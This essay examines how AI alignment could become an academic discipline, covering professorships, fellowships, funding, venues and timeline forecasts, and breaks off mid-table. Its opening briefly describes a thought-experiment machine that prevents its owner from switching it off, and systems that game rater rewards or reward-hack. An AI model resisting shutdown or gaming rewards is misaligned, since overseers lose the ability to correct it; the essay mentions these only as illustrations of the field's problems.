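# Building AI alignment as an academic discipline over several decades

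## What makes a subject an academic discipline, and what would that mean for AI alignment?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. It developed mostly outside universities. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, but most academics dismissed the subject until quite recently, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Alignment researchers have mostly trained in courses and fellowships that last weeks or months and lead to jobs at nonprofits and at the companies that train the most capable AI models.

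An older subject such as chemistry has professors, degrees, journals and textbooks, and its teachers train their successors. Alignment could develop all of this, but only slowly, so the case for trying depends on how many years remain before what researchers call transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation.

### What alignment covers

The standard illustration of a wrong goal is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in 2003. Someone gives a very capable machine the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It buys wire, then steel mills, then uses everything else that contains usable atoms. It also stops its owner from switching it off, because it couldn't make paperclips while off. The machine is pursuing the goal its owner specified, but the owner only wanted a reasonable number of paperclips. Developers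 of present systems seldom specify a goal so explicitly. They often reward behaviour that people rate highly, so a system can learn to please the raters instead of doing the task.

AI safety is a wider field than alignment. If a user asks an AI to make a poison and it does, the AI has done what the user intended. The harm is misuse, which is a safety problem but not an alignment problem. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. By that test, work on algorithmic bias or privacy belongs in the field, yet people in the safety community often treat it as marginal. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, call alignment the initial focus of AI safety, which now also includes areas such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

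Vague boundaries are a bigger problem for a university department than for a loose community, because the department's members must decide whose work counts when they hire and what students have to know to pass.

### The parts and how they fit together

In *What are academic disciplines*, Krishnan (2009) lists six characteristics of a discipline. Five are intellectual: an object of study, accumulated knowledge about it, theories that organise that knowledge, a technical vocabulary, and methods. The sixth is institutional: courses, departments and professional organisations. Alignment has an object of study, plenty of vocabulary, and at least the beginnings of accumulated knowledge, theories and methods. The institutions are the part that takes money and decades to build.

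A research career usually begins with a PhD, an apprenticeship of roughly four to six years in which a student works under a professor and writes a thesis that examiners must accept as a contribution to knowledge. Some graduates then compete for a tenure line, a university post whose holder gets permanent employment after a probation of several years. Departments own these posts, teach the courses and admit the students. Unlike a grant, which pays for a person only until the money runs out, a tenure line normally outlasts its holder because the department can refill it.

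Researchers establish their reputations through journals. In peer review, a journal editor sends each manuscript to two or three specialists, often anonymous, who look for errors and advise whether to publish. Large conferences serve much of the same function in computer science. Hiring committees rely on these publication decisions because few of their members can judge a candidate's work unaided. A textbook gathers what specialists agree on into a form that newcomers can learn from and non-specialist lecturers can teach from. A learned society is a membership body that organizes meetings, awards prizes and often runs journals. In accreditation, an approved outside body inspects a degree or institution and certifies that it meets a standard. If the standard names a subject, every accredited course has to teach it, even if the local professors disagree.

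The sociologist Jacobs (2014), in *New book — In Defense of Disciplines*, describes how disciplines tie together undergraduate degrees, graduate degrees, departments and academic job markets. In recent decades, departments have largely hired people with a credential in their own field. This creates a cycle. Someone hired to a post has to teach something, so they start a course. The course attracts students, and a few of them stay for a PhD. Some of these graduates then fill new posts and start more courses.

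The cycle in which professors train new professors is slow under any plausible assumptions. A professor who starts work in 2027 and takes on a doctoral student at once might see her graduate in 2033, start her own tenure-line post in 2035 after two years of temporary research work, and win tenure around 2041. In an illustrative calculation, each professor enrols a new doctoral student every other year, one in five of those students becomes a professor of the same subject eight years after enrolling, nobody retires, and universities fund every post. The founding group then adds nobody it has trained itself for the first eight years, after which the number of professors settles into doubling about every eleven years. Even if each professor enrolled a student every year and half of those students became professors, which is very generous, doubling would take between four and five years.

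Short training programmes, such as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) and ARENA, skip the cycle altogether. MATS, the best known, pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and Transformer reports that its applications grew roughly twentyfold in three years. A programme can change its syllabus between cohorts, and it takes participants months instead of most of a decade. But donors fund a cohort, its members move on to employers, and the path ends there. Former fellows may return as mentors, though no employer has to allow it, and each new cohort needs new money from what Transformer describes as a tight circle of funders.

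Alignment researchers also have their own substitutes for peer review. They release much of their work as preprints or as posts on the web forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in this subject. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual places, another common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Joining the Alignment Forum requires winning the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. This provides some screening, but not by reviewers who are independent of the community.

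Jacobs's *In Defense of Disciplines* recounts the social psychologist Donald Campbell's 1969 complaint about the "ethnocentrism of disciplines." Campbell argued that members of departments behave like tribes, and that important topics that fall between tribes get little or no attention. Alignment draws on computer science and philosophy but belongs squarely to neither, which is an argument for making it a discipline. Its professors might then become as inward-looking as those in other disciplines.

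### How new subjects win a place

Most new subjects meet resistance from people who already hold the posts. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross treated the newcomers as something close to a political movement: a collective effort to pursue a research programme against opposition from other scholars. Such a movement ends either by fading away or by settling into something stable, such as a school of thought, a subfield or a discipline. Frickel and Gross proposed four conditions that make a movement more likely to arise and succeed:

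1. Scholars of high status are discontented with the main tendencies of their field.
2. The movement has access to key resources, above all jobs and research money, but also equipment, data and prestige.
3. It has places where its members can spend sustained time with possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and departments.
4. Its members frame their ideas in ways that fit the concerns of scholars already in the field.

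Status matters because dissent is risky, especially for people without secure jobs. In *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age*, Veigl, Vasilyeva and Müller (2025) studied a group of biologists and philosophers who want to revise evolutionary theory. All 14 supporters they formally interviewed were tenured professors, which they say reflects the group's make-up. Even so, one opponent reportedly compared a Royal Society meeting on the proposal to letting advocates of homeopathy organise one.

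For alignment, the clearest example of the fourth condition is probably *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written about superintelligence and human extinction, which gave machine-learning researchers little to work on. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the agenda turned those worries into five technical problems. One was reward hacking, where a system finds a way to collect its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Another was robustness when conditions differ from those in training. A machine-learning researcher could work on either problem without holding any view about human extinction.

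The third and fourth conditions can also conflict. Alignment has always had places for recruits to meet. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which found a community organised around forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, with close-knit networks and a shared jargon. Those networks recruit well, but they also put outsiders off. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, likened academics' old wariness of the field to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to convert them to a religion.

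Frickel and Gross built the theory from case studies, and to their credit they included failures as well as successes. The philosopher Daniel Little, in Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), objects to calling the theory "general". He reads the four conditions as generalisations about what helps or hinders a movement, with little on how particular institutions and networks produce the result. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation, asked Frickel about practical uses. Frickel replied that if the theory was a recipe for changing a field, it was still under development. The second condition is also close to a truism, since more jobs and money are unlikely to hurt any movement.

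It still works as a test for other fields because it directs attention to which senior people complained, who paid for the posts, where students encountered the subject, and how its advocates described it to sceptical colleagues. But it measures only whether a subject gained a secure place in academia. A field can gain departments and journals while making little progress on the problem that justified them, so its usefulness needs a separate test.

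### What a textbook does to a science

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave reasons to think that a textbook is hard to write before a field agrees on its foundations, even though it looks like the easiest part of a discipline to build, since it needs no endowment or dean's approval. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used the word "paradigm" for an achievement so widely accepted that it gives a community model problems and solutions. Before a field has a paradigm, schools compete and each author starts again from first principles. Afterwards, a textbook can cover the foundations, and researchers can begin where it stops. In Kuhn's example, students of electricity became able to take the basics for granted some time between 1740 and 1780, and they turned from writing books for any educated reader to writing articles for one another.

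Kuhn thought that training within a paradigm was narrow, rigid and extremely effective. In the natural sciences of his day, students worked mainly from textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate study. This prepared them almost perfectly to solve problems within their paradigm, but rather badly to find a fresh approach. After each scientific revolution, textbooks are rewritten so that earlier scientists seem to have been working on today's questions, and students never learn that the foundations were once in dispute.

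Alignment does not obviously have agreed foundations for a textbook to set out. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, and found them divided over what counts as valid evidence. Technical researchers tended to put less value on studies of human participants. Because the sample came mainly through one conference and included ethics researchers, it may overstate the division within alignment itself. Still, a standard textbook written now would probably make one school's assumptions the starting point for a generation of students. Alignment could instead be taught like history, philosophy and the social sciences, where, Kuhn observed, students read original works alongside their textbooks, so they constantly meet rival answers and have to judge between them.

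According to Kuhn, the natural sciences usually acquired specialist journals, societies and a claim to a place in the curriculum along with their first paradigm. He made an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet a need in the wider society. Alignment belongs with these exceptions, so universities can create professorships in it without settled foundations.

But Kuhn argued that the natural sciences progress quickly partly because they are insulated from outside demands, so scientists can choose problems they expect to be able to solve. Doctors and engineers often have to work on the urgent ones. Professors of alignment would feel both pressures. Journals and tenure committees would reward work on problems that yield publishable answers, but the professors' posts would be funded to address a problem that might not yield any.

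The parts also differ greatly in cost and in how long they take to build. A lecturer can put together a reading list in a summer. A tenure line needs a university's lasting commitment, and the first student trained under it may not have a secure post for fourteen years. Accreditation usually has to wait until the field has settled enough material to certify. If transformative AI is decades away, which of these parts are worth building for alignment?

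## How far has AI alignment come in universities by late 2026?

Several universities have opened centres for AI safety research since 2016, and at least one has advertised a senior post with "alignment" in its title. But most of the people known to work on alignment full time are outside universities, and the university centres depend heavily on grants and gifts that will run out.

### How many people work on it

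In 2017 a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks from advanced AI, and by 2025 more than a thousand did, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that about 600 people did technical research and about 500 worked in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. It puts the 2022 total at 400.

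The author used an AI search tool to find organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. This method misses people whose employers don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations, such as a professor who studies alignment in an ordinary computer science department, unless the author happened to list her research group. One commenter, who works on technical safety in academia, expected such omissions to outweigh any overcounting, and the author agreed that the post really measured employment at AI safety organisations. The author also overcounted in places. The estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, was 25 people, though a researcher there guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The table also lists the nonprofit Apart Research twice.

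Two other figures suggest that the total is too low. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who came through BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs introductory courses, now have full-time AI safety roles. They would make up almost the entire field if it had only 1,100 people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which covers twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, counts 1,233 authors with at least two papers on safety and none on ethics, twice the number of technical researchers in the forum post. Both figures probably rest on looser definitions. For example, someone can write two papers on robustness without making a career of it.

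Universities account for a small share of the people in the forum post. Sixteen active entries in its technical table are recognisably university groups. Together they have about 130 people, a fifth of the technical total. Thirteen of the groups are named after a single professor, such as Sharon Li at Wisconsin–Madison or Yaodong Yang at Peking University, and may close if that professor leaves. The table lists only three technical organisations as closed, all in 2024, and two of those were at universities: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and New York University's Alignment Research Group.

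The author also fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to the technical workforce, which means it doubles in less than four years. In the earlier illustrative calculation, the number of alignment professors took about eleven years to double. The real gap may be wider, because the table has only one staff figure for each organisation and so leaves out any growth after it opened.

### How people enter the field

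Much of this growth has come through short training programmes. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security (MATS, 2026). MATS's *Summer 2026* put the cohort at 120 fellows with 100 mentors, so roughly one applicant in eighteen got a place. Figures for one cohort can't confirm the twentyfold growth that Transformer reported, but they do show that many people now want to do this work. MATS then added a ten-week autumn cohort as part of a move to three fellowships a year (MATS, 2026).

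For comparison, the School of Computing at Binghamton University, in New York State, has about 90 PhD students across all areas of computing. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that fellowships of all kinds will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026, 80,000 Hours reports. That is more people than the entire field employed in 2025, by the forum post's count.

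MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in alignment, transparency and security, though some of them would surely have done so anyway. 80,000 Hours describes jobs that attract hundreds of applicants, few of whom have what the employer wants, and says organisations have particular trouble filling senior roles. A ten-week fellowship can't do much about the shortage of senior people, because supervising other people's research takes years to learn. Universities usually teach it through a PhD followed by a junior faculty post.

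### Centres and professorships

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell opened at Berkeley in 2016, is the early model for a university alignment centre. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave it $5,555,550 over five years. The foundation explained in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) that a well-funded centre at a major university would help secure alignment's place within machine learning. It also expected the centre to make it easier for curious researchers to discuss alignment and perhaps commit their careers to it.

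All of the centre's founding researchers were already professors. Russell led it, with seven colleagues from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, most of them in computer science. The grant paid for their time and let them take on students and staff, but Open Philanthropy didn't mention any new professorship. Later affiliates seem to have joined on similar terms. CHAI's *Our People* lists Emma Pierson as an assistant professor of computer science at Berkeley, affiliated with CHAI and two other research groups. If she left, the computer science department would decide what kind of researcher to hire next.

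Posts that do belong to the centre are less secure. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) advertised a one-year job at CHAI, which was then almost ten years old. The job was for someone with a PhD who would lead projects and mentor doctoral students, at a salary of between $124,200 and $156,000. It could be extended if performance and funding allowed.

Carnegie Mellon has a newer centre, Conceptual Research on Safe AI (CoRe Safe AI), whose researchers try to anticipate problems that AI systems don't yet show. This work is unfashionable now that others can run experiments on capable models, and a university is a sensible place for it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* names Coefficient Giving as the centre's funder and announces no faculty posts, so this looks like another centre set up like Berkeley's.

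New York State has the most ambitious plan. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton, with a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million of state capital. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) calls it the first independent AI research centre at any American public university, which seems to overlook CHAI at Berkeley, also a public university. On 10 November Hochul launched it as a statewide network of more than 80 scientists, who will test the most advanced AI models and study topics such as formal verification, interpretability and alignment. They will stay at their home institutions, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), so the figure of 80 is little evidence of new jobs.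 The two co-directors, Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia, are interim and hold senior posts elsewhere.

Binghamton University may add permanent posts. Its *Open Faculty Positions in the School of Computing* lists four senior openings, including one in interpretability, alignment and "safe scientific AI" and one in the foundations of AI safety. Three of the four, including both of these, are for a "senior faculty-level or equivalent position", which could mean a job without tenure. The university has also advertised a tenure-track post in AI and society, starting in September 2026. *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society* lists AI safety as an area of interest, but includes bot detection and the integrity of online platforms under that heading. The department could therefore fill the post with someone who has never worked on alignment, and could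 do so again when that person retires.

The centre's money is also limited. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* describes the $30 million as operating money for leadership, faculty researchers and research. If the centre spent $5 million a year, for example, the gift would last six years. With an endowment, the university would instead invest the gift and spend only the income, so a post could continue indefinitely.

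### Who pays, and for how long

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety work, according to 80,000 Hours, and has been patient by the field's standards. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021), it renewed its support for CHAI in 2021 with $11,955,246 over another five years. The renewal roughly doubled the annual amount, to about $2.4 million, and extended the centre's funding to about 2026. Russell had originally estimated that CHAI could grow to spend about $7 million a year.

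Government money has grown too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its backers included the charity Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canada's AI safety institute and two British public bodies, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Later partners, including Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute, helped raise the total to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, so a company that trains frontier models is now a substantial funder of outside research on controlling them.

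UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round of grants drew more than 800 applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 60 won funding. The grants would average £450,000 if they used the full £27 million fund, but the institute plans a further round, so the average may be lower. The announcement doesn't give the length of the grants.

Some of the winners were new to the alignment community. The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT will apply mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour, to the control of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. Grants like these bring established professors into alignment quickly,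 because nobody has to create a post for them. But a doctoral student who works with Bergemann will still graduate in economics and look for a job in an economics department.

The lengths of these commitments matter as much as their size:

| Commitment | Length |
|---|---|
| MATS autumn fellowship, 2026 | 10 weeks |
| UC Berkeley research post at CHAI, 2026 | 1 year, renewable |
| Open Philanthropy grants to CHAI, 2016 and 2021 | 5 years each |
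| PhD | about 4 to 6 years |
| Probation before tenure | about 6 years |
| Leverhulme Trust grant to Russell | 10 years |
| Tenure line | No fixed end |

A student who joins a centre in the second year of a five-year grant will probably still be writing her thesis when the grant ends. An assistant professor who starts in the first year would come up for tenure about a year after it ends. The ten-year Leverhulme grant covers the whole probationary period before tenure, but its $1.5 million pays for about one research scientist on CHAI's current salary scale. A department that wants a tenure line in alignment therefore has to find the salary in its own budget or raise an endowment.

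Public science agencies could in principle offer longer grants. When CHAI opened, Russell had applied to the US National Science Foundation for a ten-year grant that Open Philanthropy estimated at $7 million to $10 million. Competition for such grants was fierce and the decision was months away, so Open Philanthropy set its own contribution without waiting. Private funders have often been quicker in this field, which helps explain why a few of them provide so much of its funding.

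### Where researchers publish

Alignment researchers can now publish in places that hiring committees respect. Safety papers regularly appear at NeurIPS and the other main machine-learning conferences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* drew on 102,329 conference papers, of which 2,874, or just under 3%, were purely about safety. None of the twelve venues it covered is devoted to alignment. Nine are general venues for machine learning, AI or language processing, and the other three specialise in AI ethics and society, in fairness and accountability, and in secure and trustworthy machine learning.

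The closest thing to a learned society is probably the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, founded in 2024. It has a staff of three, according to the forum post's table. It invites papers from both safety and ethics researchers, but its calls for papers still tend to put the two subjects in separate tracks.

CHAI held its tenth annual workshop in June 2026. The organisers planned to invite about 250 people to a retreat on the Californian coast, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). Participants could present posters, and the discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Frickel and Gross would recognise the workshop as a good place to meet recruits, though it adds little to a publication record.

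Much of the rest appears as preprints or on forums, including the Alignment Forum. The forum headcount is a fair example of how review works there. Readers questioned its definition of AI safety, named missing organisations and asked how the author had collected the data, and the author replied publicly and promised additions. Few journals review work so quickly or openly. But no editor could insist on a correction before publication, and a post like this would count for little in a tenure review. Academic studies of the field can also miss such work altogether. *Mind the Gap* excluded preprints, partly because they had not been peer reviewed, so its map of safety research omits much of what alignment researchers read.

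### The boundary with AI ethics

A university that sets up a department or degree has to decide whether alignment belongs with AI ethics. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, and who should be held responsible for them. They tend to trace these harms to the institutions that build and use the systems, whereas safety researchers more often look for a badly specified goal. The subjects still overlap, since ethicists who want automated decisions to be transparent to the people affected need some of the same tools as interpretability researchers.

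Some ethicists argue that talk of human extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is harming now. In turn, some engineers object that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, measures the divide between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, searched the conference papers for them, and had a language model discard irrelevant matches. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those that matched both as mixed. The two pure groups were almost equal in size, and fewer than one paper in ten was mixed.

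They then built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and reported that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Their percentages imply that the figure would have been about 50% if the same authors had chosen partners without regard to field, so the preference for working within one's own community is fairly strong.

The divide between safety and ethics is probably less stark than the headline figure suggests. The paper classifies 51% of the authors in the network as mixed, meaning their work touched both subjects. Yet the reported percentages are exactly consistent with every collaboration being within safety, within ethics, or between the two. The calculation therefore seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to one side.

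Roytburg and Miller also concluded that a handful of people connect the two communities. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of that concentration comes from having a few very prolific people at the centre of the co-authorship network, and would appear however one divided the authors. Another of their tests gives clearer evidence of a separation, though not a huge one. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps through the network, against 21.5% with shuffled labels.

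Universities are already blurring the boundary between AI alignment and AI ethics. Binghamton University's centre has a research pillar called values alignment, which the university defines as work to ensure that AI systems follow ethical guidelines, with safeguards against harmful and unexpected behaviour. The Alignment Project, by contrast, focuses on how to build AI that follows human intent and stays under human control. A subject combining the two would attract more students and make it easier to win a dean's support. It could also use up the few available posts on research that has little to do with controlling systems more capable than people.

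### Which parts are in place

By late 2026, alignment had research money, more recruits than positions, several university centres and regular access to respected conferences, but other parts of the discipline were rudimentary. Its main association was new and also covered AI ethics, and the tenure lines open to its researchers were mostly in departments with other priorities. There were courses, but no accreditation and no textbook that most specialists accepted.

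The most serious gap is the lack of tenure lines reserved for alignment. Ten years after CHAI opened, none of these centres has created any, though the posts at Binghamton come closest.

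## Which kinds of field-building become worthwhile when there are decades to work with?

If a university agreed in 2027 to create a donor-funded professorship in alignment, it might take a year to fill the post, and the professor's first doctoral student would graduate around 2034. The donor could instead fund a fellowship whose members start work within six months. The fellowship is the better choice if transformative AI arrives in 2029. If it arrives in 2060, the professor could have trained more than a dozen researchers, some of whom would have students of their own. Nobody knows the date, so the donor has to weigh both possibilities.

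### Ord's argument about timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on risks that threaten humanity's survival. He began with a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help, so other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more the closer in time it is to the danger. Someone who spent a decade making self-improving AI safer might then learn that another risk mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done her work anyway. She would have achieved more by starting later, though she could not reasonably have foreseen this.

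Some kinds of work benefit from an early start. One is course setting, which means finding out that an effort is heading the wrong way and redirecting it. Ord's example was a movement that trains specialists in a single risk when it should be preparing people who could work on several. Its members waste less effort if they notice the mistake early.

Another is self-improvement, which means any lasting improvement in what a person or organisation can do that needs little upkeep. Education is the clearest example, since a degree taken at 20 stays useful for longer than one taken at 50. Growth means using labour now to have more later. Ord thought that an extra hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, because recruits bring in more recruits. The compounding stops once most people who are easy to interest have joined.

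Some work has serial depth, meaning that its steps have to happen in order. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If a research problem needs a long chain of discoveries, a thousand people working for one year may achieve much less than fifty people working for twenty. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others. He couldn't say how many years ahead such research had to begin, and the examples he knew from business spanned a couple of years at most.

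Training and institution-building count mainly as self-improvement and growth. A PhD increases what one person can do for the rest of her career. A professorship does this for a series of students, and the department can refill it without a new fundraising campaign. A professorship therefore meets Ord's condition of low upkeep much better than a research centre that has to renew its grant every five years.

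Training people also depends less than research does on predicting which work will be needed. Ord argued that general-purpose resources, such as money, influence and committed supporters, hold their value best because people can redirect them once the final steps become clear. A tenured professor can drop a line of research that turns out to be useless, but an accreditation standard that requires every student to learn it is much harder to change.

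Ord guessed at the size of these effects. Because of nearsightedness, specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much. He said someone should try to model the effects quantitatively.

He also gave several caveats. A movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse. Some specialist research has to come early because people need it to judge whether a risk is credible. Early research might also give the subject enough academic credibility to attract mainstream researchers, who could do far more work than the founders. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared two years later, is a good example because the people it drew in may have mattered more than any early solution.

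Read literally, Ord's 2014 argument now favours moving effort from field-building into direct research. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, and he recommended spending more of the first decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, with direct research to follow. That decade ended in 2024, so anyone who wants to found professorships in 2027 has to show that enough time remains for them to be useful.

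### Planning over a broad spread of dates

Ord returned to the question in March 2026 in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argued that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to rule out most of their estimates, and most of these experts have wide distributions themselves.

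Ord forecast when AI would be able to take over the world if it were misaligned and would be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away (about 2029 to 2126), with a 10% chance that it would arrive earlier and a 10% chance that it would arrive later.

Ord applied this to writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect, counting planning, writing, publisher's delays and finding readers. He gave transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Projects often differ in value by much more than that 20% loss. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival.

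His list of slow projects worth considering includes founding a research field, completing a PhD and training promising students. As evidence, he pointed to AI governance. Allan Dafoe was trying to found that field when the two met ten years earlier, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. This shows that a field can grow within a decade, though he chose the example because it had worked.

Ord also described the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030 and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, so even he left substantial room for a late arrival.

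Still, the two distributions have very different consequences for slow work. With a median of 2030, a book begun in March 2026 would more likely than not come too late, so it would keep less than half its value instead of 80%. The milestones differ, but that doesn't explain most of the gap.

### What forecasters expected by late 2026

Kokotajlo's figures were out of date by November. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, responded with new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect that 2027 will probably bring AI systems so good at research that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give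 a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Ord was forecasting when AI would double the pace of science, which could happen some time after a system has these abilities.

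Larger groups have given later dates. As of February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave an average 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The latest dates come from a panel of AI experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplied together, these figures give about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. However, the survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

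The panel's record suggests moving its dates earlier. In April and May, its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. One model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress, with superforecasters among the worst. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. If Hassabis's forecast were delayed in the same proportion, AGI would arrive in two to nine years, though a rule based on such short predictions may not hold for longer ones.

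Other writers think the November revisions went too far. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied the automation of AI research at one company. People with long timelines often accept that AI research will speed up but doubt that this will quickly produce AI that outperforms experts in other fields, where training data may be much harder to collect. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that task lengths extrapolated from public benchmarks were 33 times those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times those measured inside Google.

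Tadepalli's objection seems to me the stronger of the two, because the date of transformative AI depends so much on the step from automated AI research to everything else. Even so, the November evidence should probably shift Ord's March distribution earlier. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), writing for the institute that published Ord's essay, called that evidence a strong update towards shorter timelines.

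### A worked example

Suppose that a given sum of money buys a project worth *v* a year. The benefits begin after a delay of *d* years and stop when transformative AI arrives, *A* years from now. If AI arrives before the project has begun to pay off, the project is worth nothing. Its expected value is

*v* × E[max(0, *A* − *d*)]

where E stands for an average over the possible arrival dates, weighted by their probabilities. This is the value of one useful year multiplied by the expected number of useful years.

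The two distributions below are illustrative. The early one, which loosely follows the November forecasts, gives a 50% chance of arrival in 2 years, 30% in 4 years, 15% in 10 years and 5% in 25 years. The broad one gives a 20% chance to each of 3, 8, 12, 25 and 50 years. This matches Ord's median and his 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years, but leaves out his small chance of a century or more, which would dominate the average.

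Under the broad distribution, a six-month programme has 2.5, 7.5, 11.5, 24.5 or 49.5 useful years, which average 19.1. A new professorship whose first student graduates after seven years has 0, 1, 5, 18 or 43, which average 13.4. The same sum gives the other figures:

| Project | Delay in years | Expected useful years, early distribution | Expected useful years, broad distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
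| Short training programme | 0.5 | 4.45 | 19.1 |
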